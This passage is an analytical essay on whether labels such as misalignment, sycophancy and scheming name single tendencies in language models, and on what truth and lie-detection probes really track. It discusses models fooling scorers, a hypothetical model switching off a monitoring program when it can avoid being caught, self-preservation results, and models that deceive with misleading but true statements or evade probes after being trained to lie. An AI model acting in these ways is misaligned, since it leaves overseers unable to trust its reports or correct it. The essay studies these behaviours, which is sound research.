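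Training experiments sometimes favour lumping. In the best-known example, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write code with security flaws and found that the models also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. If misalignment were a collection of unrelated faults, we wouldn't expect training in one to bring out the others. The wider misbehaviour didn't appear when the requests in the training data were for insecure code to use in a computer security class, so writing flawed code alone can't explain it. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) mention this work along with a study in which training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic.

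Behaviours that occur together don't always match a category we already have a word for. Hahm and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models learned outdated names for birds and then behaved in other ways as if it were the nineteenth century. One explanation is that training on a behaviour strengthens a whole persona that the model associates with it. Training on insecure code may strengthen a malicious persona, and training on old bird names may strengthen a Victorian one.

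Hahm and colleagues tested how such associations arise by creating some of their own:

1. They wrote 1,000 documents about an invented character with two unrelated behaviours. For example, an alien called Quanquer is interested in quantum mechanics and plans to conquer humanity. They mixed these documents with ordinary web text and trained a model on them.
2. They trained the same model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the behaviours, such as the interest in quantum mechanics.
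3. They asked the model ten questions about the other behaviour, ten times each, and counted how many of the 100 answers showed it.

The untrained behaviour never appeared after only one of the two training stages, but after both it appeared in 23 to 93 percent of answers, depending on the model and the character. A model that had learned only to express an interest in quantum mechanics began to state that it aimed to subjugate humanity.

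The link was fairly specific. If the second stage taught an interest in chemistry or artificial intelligence instead, the model expressed the wish to conquer humanity in at most 10 percent of answers. Links could also form chains. In one case, some documents paired explaining science like a rubber duck with discouraging friendships, and others paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. Training on the rubber-duck style alone then led the model to recommend whisky in 64 percent of answers.

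The documents may account for some of this specificity. The instructions for writing documents about a character who loves owls and acacia trees included the statement that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree. A model that absorbed this was taught that only owl-lovers choose acacias. Hahm and colleagues created these links on purpose, with small models and concentrated training data, so we don't know how common similar links are in models that learn from ordinary text.

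Even so, the experiment complicates the evidence for lumping, because whether a list of behaviours belongs together can differ from one model to another. This is much less of a concern with rats. "Likes owls or likes acacias" looks as gerrymandered as "parsnip or basket", but in a model that has been given the right documents, training on one preference brings out the other. The grouping therefore supports a prediction only in models that have been given those documents.

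The same may be true of "misalignment". Models learn from a great deal of writing in which dishonest characters are also cruel and greedy. This could be enough to make dishonesty, cruelty and greed occur together in a model, without any deeper connection between them. The source of the association hardly matters for predicting the effects of training, but it matters more for judging whether a result will hold for a model with different training data.

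The study of warmth found that friendliness increases sycophancy, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise and agreement are separate. These findings are compatible because warmth isn't the same thing as praise, and further training changes a model much more widely than a push along one direction does. Behaviours can share a cause in training and still be separately adjustable afterwards.

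### How the scoring rule decides what counts

Even a narrow category can become a mixture because of how researchers score it. Researchers often test for sycophancy by having a user disagree with a model and counting how often the model changes its answer. According to *BASIL* (2025), some of these changes may be rational, because what the user says can be evidence.

Suppose a model gives answer P a 70 percent chance of being right and answer Q a 30 percent chance, and a user then says the answer is Q. If users who offer an answer to such questions choose correctly between the two 80 percent of the time, the odds of P to Q become 70 × 20 to 30 × 80, or 1,400 to 2,400. Q now has a 63 percent chance, and the model should switch. If users are right only 60 percent of the time, the odds are 2,800 to 1,800. P still has a 61 percent chance, and switching would be a mistake. A test that counts every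 switch as sycophancy labels both cases the same, so a model that learns well from knowledgeable users may look worse than one that ignores them.

We could count as sycophancy only switches from a right answer to a wrong one. This would leave out sycophancy in matters of opinion, where there may be no right answer. It would also include cases where the model switched for good reasons but the user happened to be wrong.

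A behaviour category is also ambiguous when researchers use a prompt to bring out the behaviour, because they can count either every reply to that prompt or only the replies that show the behaviour. *Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin, 2026) compared the two rules on the same 720 replies. Half came from models with a prompt that encouraged sycophancy, emotional dependence or false claims to remember things, and half from models with a neutral prompt. Only 61 percent of the replies given under the encouraging prompts showed the encouraged trait.

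Shin then asked which of two instruments was better at spotting the trait. One was a small language model that he had built for the purpose, and the other was a large general-purpose model acting as a judge. He measured how likely each was to rate a positive example above a negative one, where 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin:

| What counts as positive | Small model | Large judge |
|---|---|---|
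| The prompt encouraged the trait | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| The reply showed the trait | 0.69 | 0.81 |

On the same replies, the small model scores higher under one rule and the large judge scores higher under the other. A reader told only that an instrument detects sycophancy with a score of 0.80 couldn't tell which of these abilities it had.

This reversal came partly from the form of the answers, since the small model gave a graded score while the large model, used as a judge, could only answer yes or no. When both gave graded scores, they detected the prompt about equally well, but the large model was far better at detecting the trait (0.96 against 0.69). The rule for counting positives still changed the gap between them by about 0.2 each time. Another automatic judge decided which replies showed the trait, so the large model's lead may come partly from similarities in how the two judges classify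 replies, and human labels would be a better check.

A scoring rule can also change the result of a test of ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports a "time horizon" for each model, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. If a model cheats in some attempts, its time horizon depends on how the testers count those attempts.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model attempts tasks of a certain length 100 times. It solves 40 honestly, passes 30 by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program, and fails 30:

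- If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40 percent.
- If we leave out the attempts with cheating, it is 40 out of 70, or 57 percent.
- If cheating counts as success, it is 70 percent.

Tasks of this length count as too long for the model under only one of the three rules. If its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in that rate can greatly change the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

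When cheating counts as success, "success" means "solved the task or fooled the scorer". A model that solved 70 tasks honestly would probably do well on similar tasks for a customer, but a model that passed 70 by fooling the scorer on 30 of them might give the customer 30 pieces of work that only look finished. Counting cheating as failure can also mislead, since a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been unavailable. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as it did on the others, but it may have cheated on the hardest ones. Reporting honest successes, cheating and honest failures separately would be more informative.

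### The dispute over "scheming"

"Scheming" is harder to score than cheating because it refers to a purpose. A model schemes if it secretly and strategically pursues goals that its developers or users didn't intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. They argue that the ape researchers read human traits into animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They see similar faults in work on scheming, including experiments without proper control conditions and descriptions that assume a model has intentions.

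The disjunction problem arises if several different processes can produce the behaviour that researchers call scheming. Imagine that a model switches off a monitoring program in 20 of 100 runs. It may have been following an instruction to finish its task no matter what, treating the program as an ordinary technical fault, or imitating stories about rogue machines. Or it may have switched the program off so that nobody could stop it from pursuing some other goal. "Attempted to evade oversight" is true of all these runs, but only the last explanation fits the definition of scheming.

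A single striking case is enough to show that a model is able to behave in this way, which is worth knowing early when the possible harm is great. But it can't show how often or why the model does so, and it doesn't support the claim that models have a general tendency to scheme.

Another reply is that words like "scheming" needn't imply anything about a model's inner life. We describe chess programs as attacking the queen because this helps us predict their moves. Similarly, we can use "scheming" for any behaviour that varies with circumstances as a schemer's would, and test whether a model's behaviour does. Suppose we delete the instruction to finish the task at all costs, and the number of runs in which the model switches off the monitor falls from 20 to 2. The instruction was then responsible for most of them. Suppose instead that the number stays near 20, but falls to 3 when the model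 learns that its developers read every log. We would expect this from a model that acts against its developers' wishes only when it can avoid being caught.

This reply seems to me more promising, though it relies on control conditions and a theory that makes predictions, which is much of what Summerfield and colleagues ask for. It also leaves open whether the behaviours that researchers classify as scheming belong together. Petrova and Burden's scheming category includes long-term sabotage, seeking power and favouring oneself in judgements. Models did much worse on sabotage (3.1 out of 5 on average) than on favouring themselves (4.6), but that could just be because some scenarios were harder than others. The weak link between self-preservation and everything else is more relevant. A model with a secret long-term goal would usually have a reason to avoid being shut down, so if scheming were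 one tendency, we would expect models prone to sabotage to be prone to self-preservation too. The sample was small, so this is only slight evidence against a single tendency.

### Categories that follow the harm

Some people who use these labels do not need each one to refer to a single tendency. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot described a bereavement fare policy that did not exist. The customer had lost money whether the chatbot was deceptive, confused or badly programmed. A law that made companies pay only for "deceptive" chatbots would lead to long arguments about causes and leave many customers without compensation.

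A deliberately mixed category suits this purpose, as "due a painkiller" suited the laboratory that wanted to avoid leaving animals in pain. A regulator might require companies to report any incident in which an AI system loses a customer's data, causes an injury or gives false information that costs someone money. These incidents needn't have anything in common except that people want to prevent them or be compensated for them. Petrova and Burden cite a public database that recorded 233 incidents involving AI in 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023. The figure is a useful rough sign of a growing problem, even though the incidents had many different causes.

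Harm-based categories should measure harm, which a plain count of failures often doesn't do. Suppose a false answer from model A costs £50 to put right, and a concealed action by model B costs £2,000. If each model fails on 100 of the 1,000 test items, both score 10 percent for deception, but A's failures cost £5,000 and B's cost £200,000. An insurer could reasonably combine the two behaviours in one figure, but it should add up the costs rather than the failures.

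Such a category also gives little guidance on how to reduce the harm. Suppose reported incidents fall by half after companies install fact-checking programs. The fall may have come entirely from companies whose models gave false answers, in which case requiring the programs everywhere would do nothing about models that conceal what they have done. To choose a remedy, a regulator would have to sort the incidents by cause, and it can do that only if the reports describe what each system did as well as how much damage followed. Bean and colleagues similarly advise benchmark designers to measure the parts of a composite separately, though they allow that a combined score can be useful when no single measure is adequate.

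## What a probe inside a language model detects

A chatbot may give the same false answer as a lie or as an honest mistake. To tell which, we need to know whether the model had the right answer but gave another. Some researchers try to find out with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a network's internal activity. A probe for truth raises the same problem as the symbol X, because several properties besides truth could trigger it.

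### How to build a truth probe

A language model turns each word of a text into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which revises them in the light of the words that came before. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe how to train a probe on this activity:

1. Collect true and false statements that the model is in a position to know about, and label them. "Scandium has the atomic number of 21" is true, and "Alan Turing invented the power loom" is false.
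2. Feed each statement to the model and record the numbers for the last word at one layer. By that point the activity can reflect the whole sentence.
3. Fit a classifier that turns these numbers into a score between 0 and 1, and adjust it until the scores are close to the labels.
4. Test the classifier on statements about a topic that was not in the training set.

In the simplest kind of probe, the classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If h is the list of numbers and w the list of weights, the score is

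p = σ(w · h)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers often call w a "truth direction".

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a more complex probe that Azaria and Mitchell designed, using a model with 33 billion parameters. Probes trained on other topics classified 81 to 83 percent of scientific facts correctly. But a probe learns to match the labels, and Levinstein and Herrmann list many properties that would match them about as well as truth does, such as "true and commonly believed", "true and expressed in the style of Wikipedia", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "believed by person X".

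Labelling errors can even favour the wrong property. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 statements are false but asserted in textbooks, and the researchers have labelled them true. A probe that tracks truth matches 980 labels, while one that tracks "true or asserted in textbooks" matches all 1,000. The disjunction fits the labels better than truth does, just as "dog or fox" fits the occurrences of X better than "dog" does.

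### Sentences with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether their probes detected truth by trying them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained without such sentences got only 37 to 41 percent of negated facts right, worse than chance. Further training on the original facts and on 550 negated statements about companies raised their accuracy to between 53 and 60 percent. The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative statements but not in negated ones.

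In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) ran a similar test on newer models and probed every layer. They trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They measured the chance that a probe ranks a true statement above a false one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. In layers 4 to 10 of a 32-layer model, this chance was close to 0, but in the middle layers the probes generalised well.

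A score near 0 is more informative than a score of 0.5, because it means the probe gets almost everything backwards. We would expect this if the early probes detected whether the city and the country go together. Paris and France do, which makes the plain sentence true and the negated one false. Poulis and colleagues' analysis fits this explanation. At layer 7, a direction whose classification flips when "not" appears accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, and a direction unaffected by "not" accounted for about 10 percent. By layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and after that the direction unaffected by "not" accounted for the larger share.

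The failure on negated sentences depends partly on which layers researchers probe. This can't fully explain the 2023 result, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann read the model's activity from the last few layers. Poulis and colleagues also found that probes generalise much less well to statements that take several steps to check, such as a claim about how many of five listed cities are in Germany.

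### Probes trained without labels

Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels altogether. They reasoned that a model that knows whether cats are mammals should treat "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" as opposites. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be a probe's scores for the two versions. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a probe that makes this total as small as possible over many questions:

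(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part of the formula penalises scores that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises hedging, such as giving both versions 0.5. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. For example, suppose p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for the rest. The scores always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the total penalty is zero.

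Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether such a probe turns up in practice. With ordinary prompts, contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The researchers then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, and many of the probes sorted the prompts by the added word instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than whether the review was positive.

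Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may have detected only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, so even "Alice's opinion" may be the wrong description of what the probes found. The disjunction problem therefore also affects attempts to explain why a probe failed.

### Newer tests of truth and lying

Some later results are more favourable. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on simple facts and tested them on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. In one model, these probes generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself, which would be surprising if they had learned only the phrasing of the simple facts. However, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reworded statements without changing their meaning, so that they looked less like the text the models had learned from. It concludes that models' representations of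 truth rely on superficial resemblance to that text.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of truth in a model with 70 billion parameters, including truths by definition, ordinary facts and facts within fiction, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on and transferred well to the others. The probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer for one the user prefers. The extra training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant seems partly responsible, since the corresponding figure was 0.74 before that training and 0.62 after.

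A probe trained on all the kinds of lie together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has general truth directions as well as narrow ones, and that a probe trained on one kind can miss the general ones. They may be right, but good scores on the kinds used in training are weak evidence. Like a direction taken from mixed examples of sycophancy, the probe may combine several narrow detectors, in which case its content is disjunctive. A better test is to train the probe without one kind of lie and see whether it still detects that kind.

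*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses this kind of test, scoring each probe on types of lie it wasn't trained on. In the training data, a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. If the honest replies came from runs without such an instruction, a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. Testing on new types of lie would help to expose this only if the model told those lies without being instructed to.

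Prompted lies may also be unusually easy to catch. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four detectors on 31 models that had been prompted to lie, and all four did better on more capable models. Cooney then trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed, and checked the hidden beliefs against the models' written reasoning. On these 13 models, every detector that used internal activity or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed in the reasoning.

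Even a perfect detector of falsehoods would miss some deception. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

### What wider test sets can rule out

Each of these tests uses cases that have one candidate property but not the other. "Bats are blind" is commonly believed but false, so a set of popular misconceptions can separate "true" from "commonly believed". Similar tests can exclude many other rivals, but Levinstein and Herrmann identify one that no labelled test can exclude, "true and verifiable". Researchers can label a statement only if they can find out whether it is true, so "true" and "true and verifiable" coincide on every test set. They differ on questions that people can't answer, where a lie detector for a very capable model would be most useful.

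Labels also record what is true, not what the model has learned. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that may never have encountered the city of Bissau. If it hasn't, it has learned nothing about whether a statement on Bissau is true, but a probe with two answers still has to classify the statement as true or false. When the probe gets such a statement wrong, we can't tell whether it misread the model or the model had no relevant information to detect.

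### Evidence for us and content for the model

A probe that was right about every statement we tried might still not show what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann explain why with an analogy. A man forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. His forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, and the uncle buys shares according to his own beliefs. Similarly, if we took a probe from an early layer in Poulis and colleagues' experiment and reversed its output whenever a sentence contained "not", it would be nearly always right, although the activity it measures may only reflect which cities and countries go together.

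A probe's output may indicate a property to a researcher even if the internal state does not represent that property for the model. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed three conditions for a state to represent a property: the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. A successful probe establishes only the first condition. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, stress that information can be present and easy to decode without affecting what the system does.

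For some purposes, it is enough that a state indicates lying. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it lets through. Suppose that both are 82 percent, and that one reply in 100 is a lie. Out of 10,000 replies, the detector flags 82 of the 100 lies and 1,782 of the 9,900 honest replies. Only about 4 percent of the flagged replies are lies, so a flag alone is far too little evidence to accuse a model of lying. But someone looking for lies could read only the flagged replies, fewer than a fifth of the total, and still find most of the lies. They could do this without taking a view on what the state represents, provided that the error rates hold for the replies in question.

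### Changing the state and watching the output

To find out whether a model uses a state, researchers can change the state and see what happens to the output, as they did with sycophancy and praise. When Ying and colleagues did this with their truth directions, pushing the model's activity along a narrow direction made it more confident in right answers relative to wrong ones, but pushing along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. So when the model answers, it may make little use of the direction that best fits the word "true".

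An effect on the output doesn't establish what a direction means either. If pushing along a direction makes a model accept more statements, the direction might mean "true", "commonly believed" or just "say yes". We could narrow this down by asking the model whether bats are blind and, separately, whether most people think they are. Pushing along a direction that means "commonly believed" should affect the answer about what people think, while pushing along one that means "say yes" should affect both answers.

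### How a network can misrepresent

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer a more exact account of what a state does. Their main example is a task with two pairs of objects, in which the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm works out whether the first pair matches (B1), then whether the second does (B2), and then whether B1 and B2 agree. To check whether some activity in a network plays the part of B2, we can swap it between inputs:

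1. Run the network on an input whose second pair matches, and record the activity.
2. Run it on an input whose second pair doesn't match, and put the recorded activity in place of the new activity.
3. See whether the network now answers as if the second pair matched.

If the results of such changes always agree with the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that it leaves out detail but correctly describes the causes and effects. The activity's role in producing the answer then makes it represent whether the second pair matches.

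Suppose the network treats one pair of slightly different faces as a match and gives the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues note that a rival algorithm, in which B2 means "the same, or this particular pair", would fit the network perfectly. Under that algorithm the network makes no mistake, whereas we would naturally say that it misrepresents the faces as the same. This is Fodor's problem again, with the pair of faces in place of the fox.

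They suggest two reasons to prefer the simpler algorithm. It may be a better guide to new cases, and the larger system may treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it. The first reason seems weak here, because the rival algorithm makes the same predictions about every other pair and is right about this one. The second is better, because if further training makes the network tell the two faces apart, we can explain the change by saying that the network was getting something wrong. But a network that gets no further training may have no tendency to correct the answer.

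New cases matter more for another difficulty, which Sutter and colleagues raised in 2025. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, almost any algorithm counts as an abstraction of almost any network that solves the task, if we can match the network's activity to the algorithm's steps in any way we like. The required matchings look gerrymandered. Geiger and colleagues accept that such matchings give implementations in a minimal sense, but deny that all of them explain much. A useful matching should still work on inputs that we didn't use to find it. For instance, if we found B2 using faces, it should also register whether two arrows point the same way.

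### What the training was for

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that covariance can't determine what a network represents. They apply Fodor's argument to claims that large models are converging on a single picture of reality. The evidence for convergence is that different models increasingly group the same inputs together. But if two models both grouped distant foxes with dogs, this wouldn't show whether either represents dogs or "dogs or foxes". Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a state does for the rest of the system. Language models didn't evolve, but on Shea's theory learning can also give a state a function.

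Baker and colleagues show how a task can rule out a disjunction. The brain's fusiform face area may also respond to electrical sockets that look like faces. If we consider only what the area's activity correlates with, the activity represents "face or socket". If the area's task is to identify other people, a response to a socket is an error. But whether the response counts as an error depends on how we describe the task, and researchers may disagree about that.

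A language model's original task is to predict the next word of texts that people have written. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to favour states that track the beliefs of different groups and individuals, since people write what they believe. On a page by someone who thinks the earth is flat, a state that tracks what the writer would say predicts the next word better than one that tracks what is true. Tracking truth can still help with prediction, as in a table of correct sums, so the task doesn't rule out states that do so.

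Later training may give the same states new functions. If people reward the answers they think are right, training favours tracking the truth and tracking the raters' beliefs equally, except where the raters are wrong, when it favours tracking their beliefs. If the reward instead depends on whether a program runs or a proof passes an automatic check, the raters' mistakes don't affect it. A state could therefore come to track truth in programming and popular opinion in history, and a probe trained on both subjects would detect "true or widely believed".
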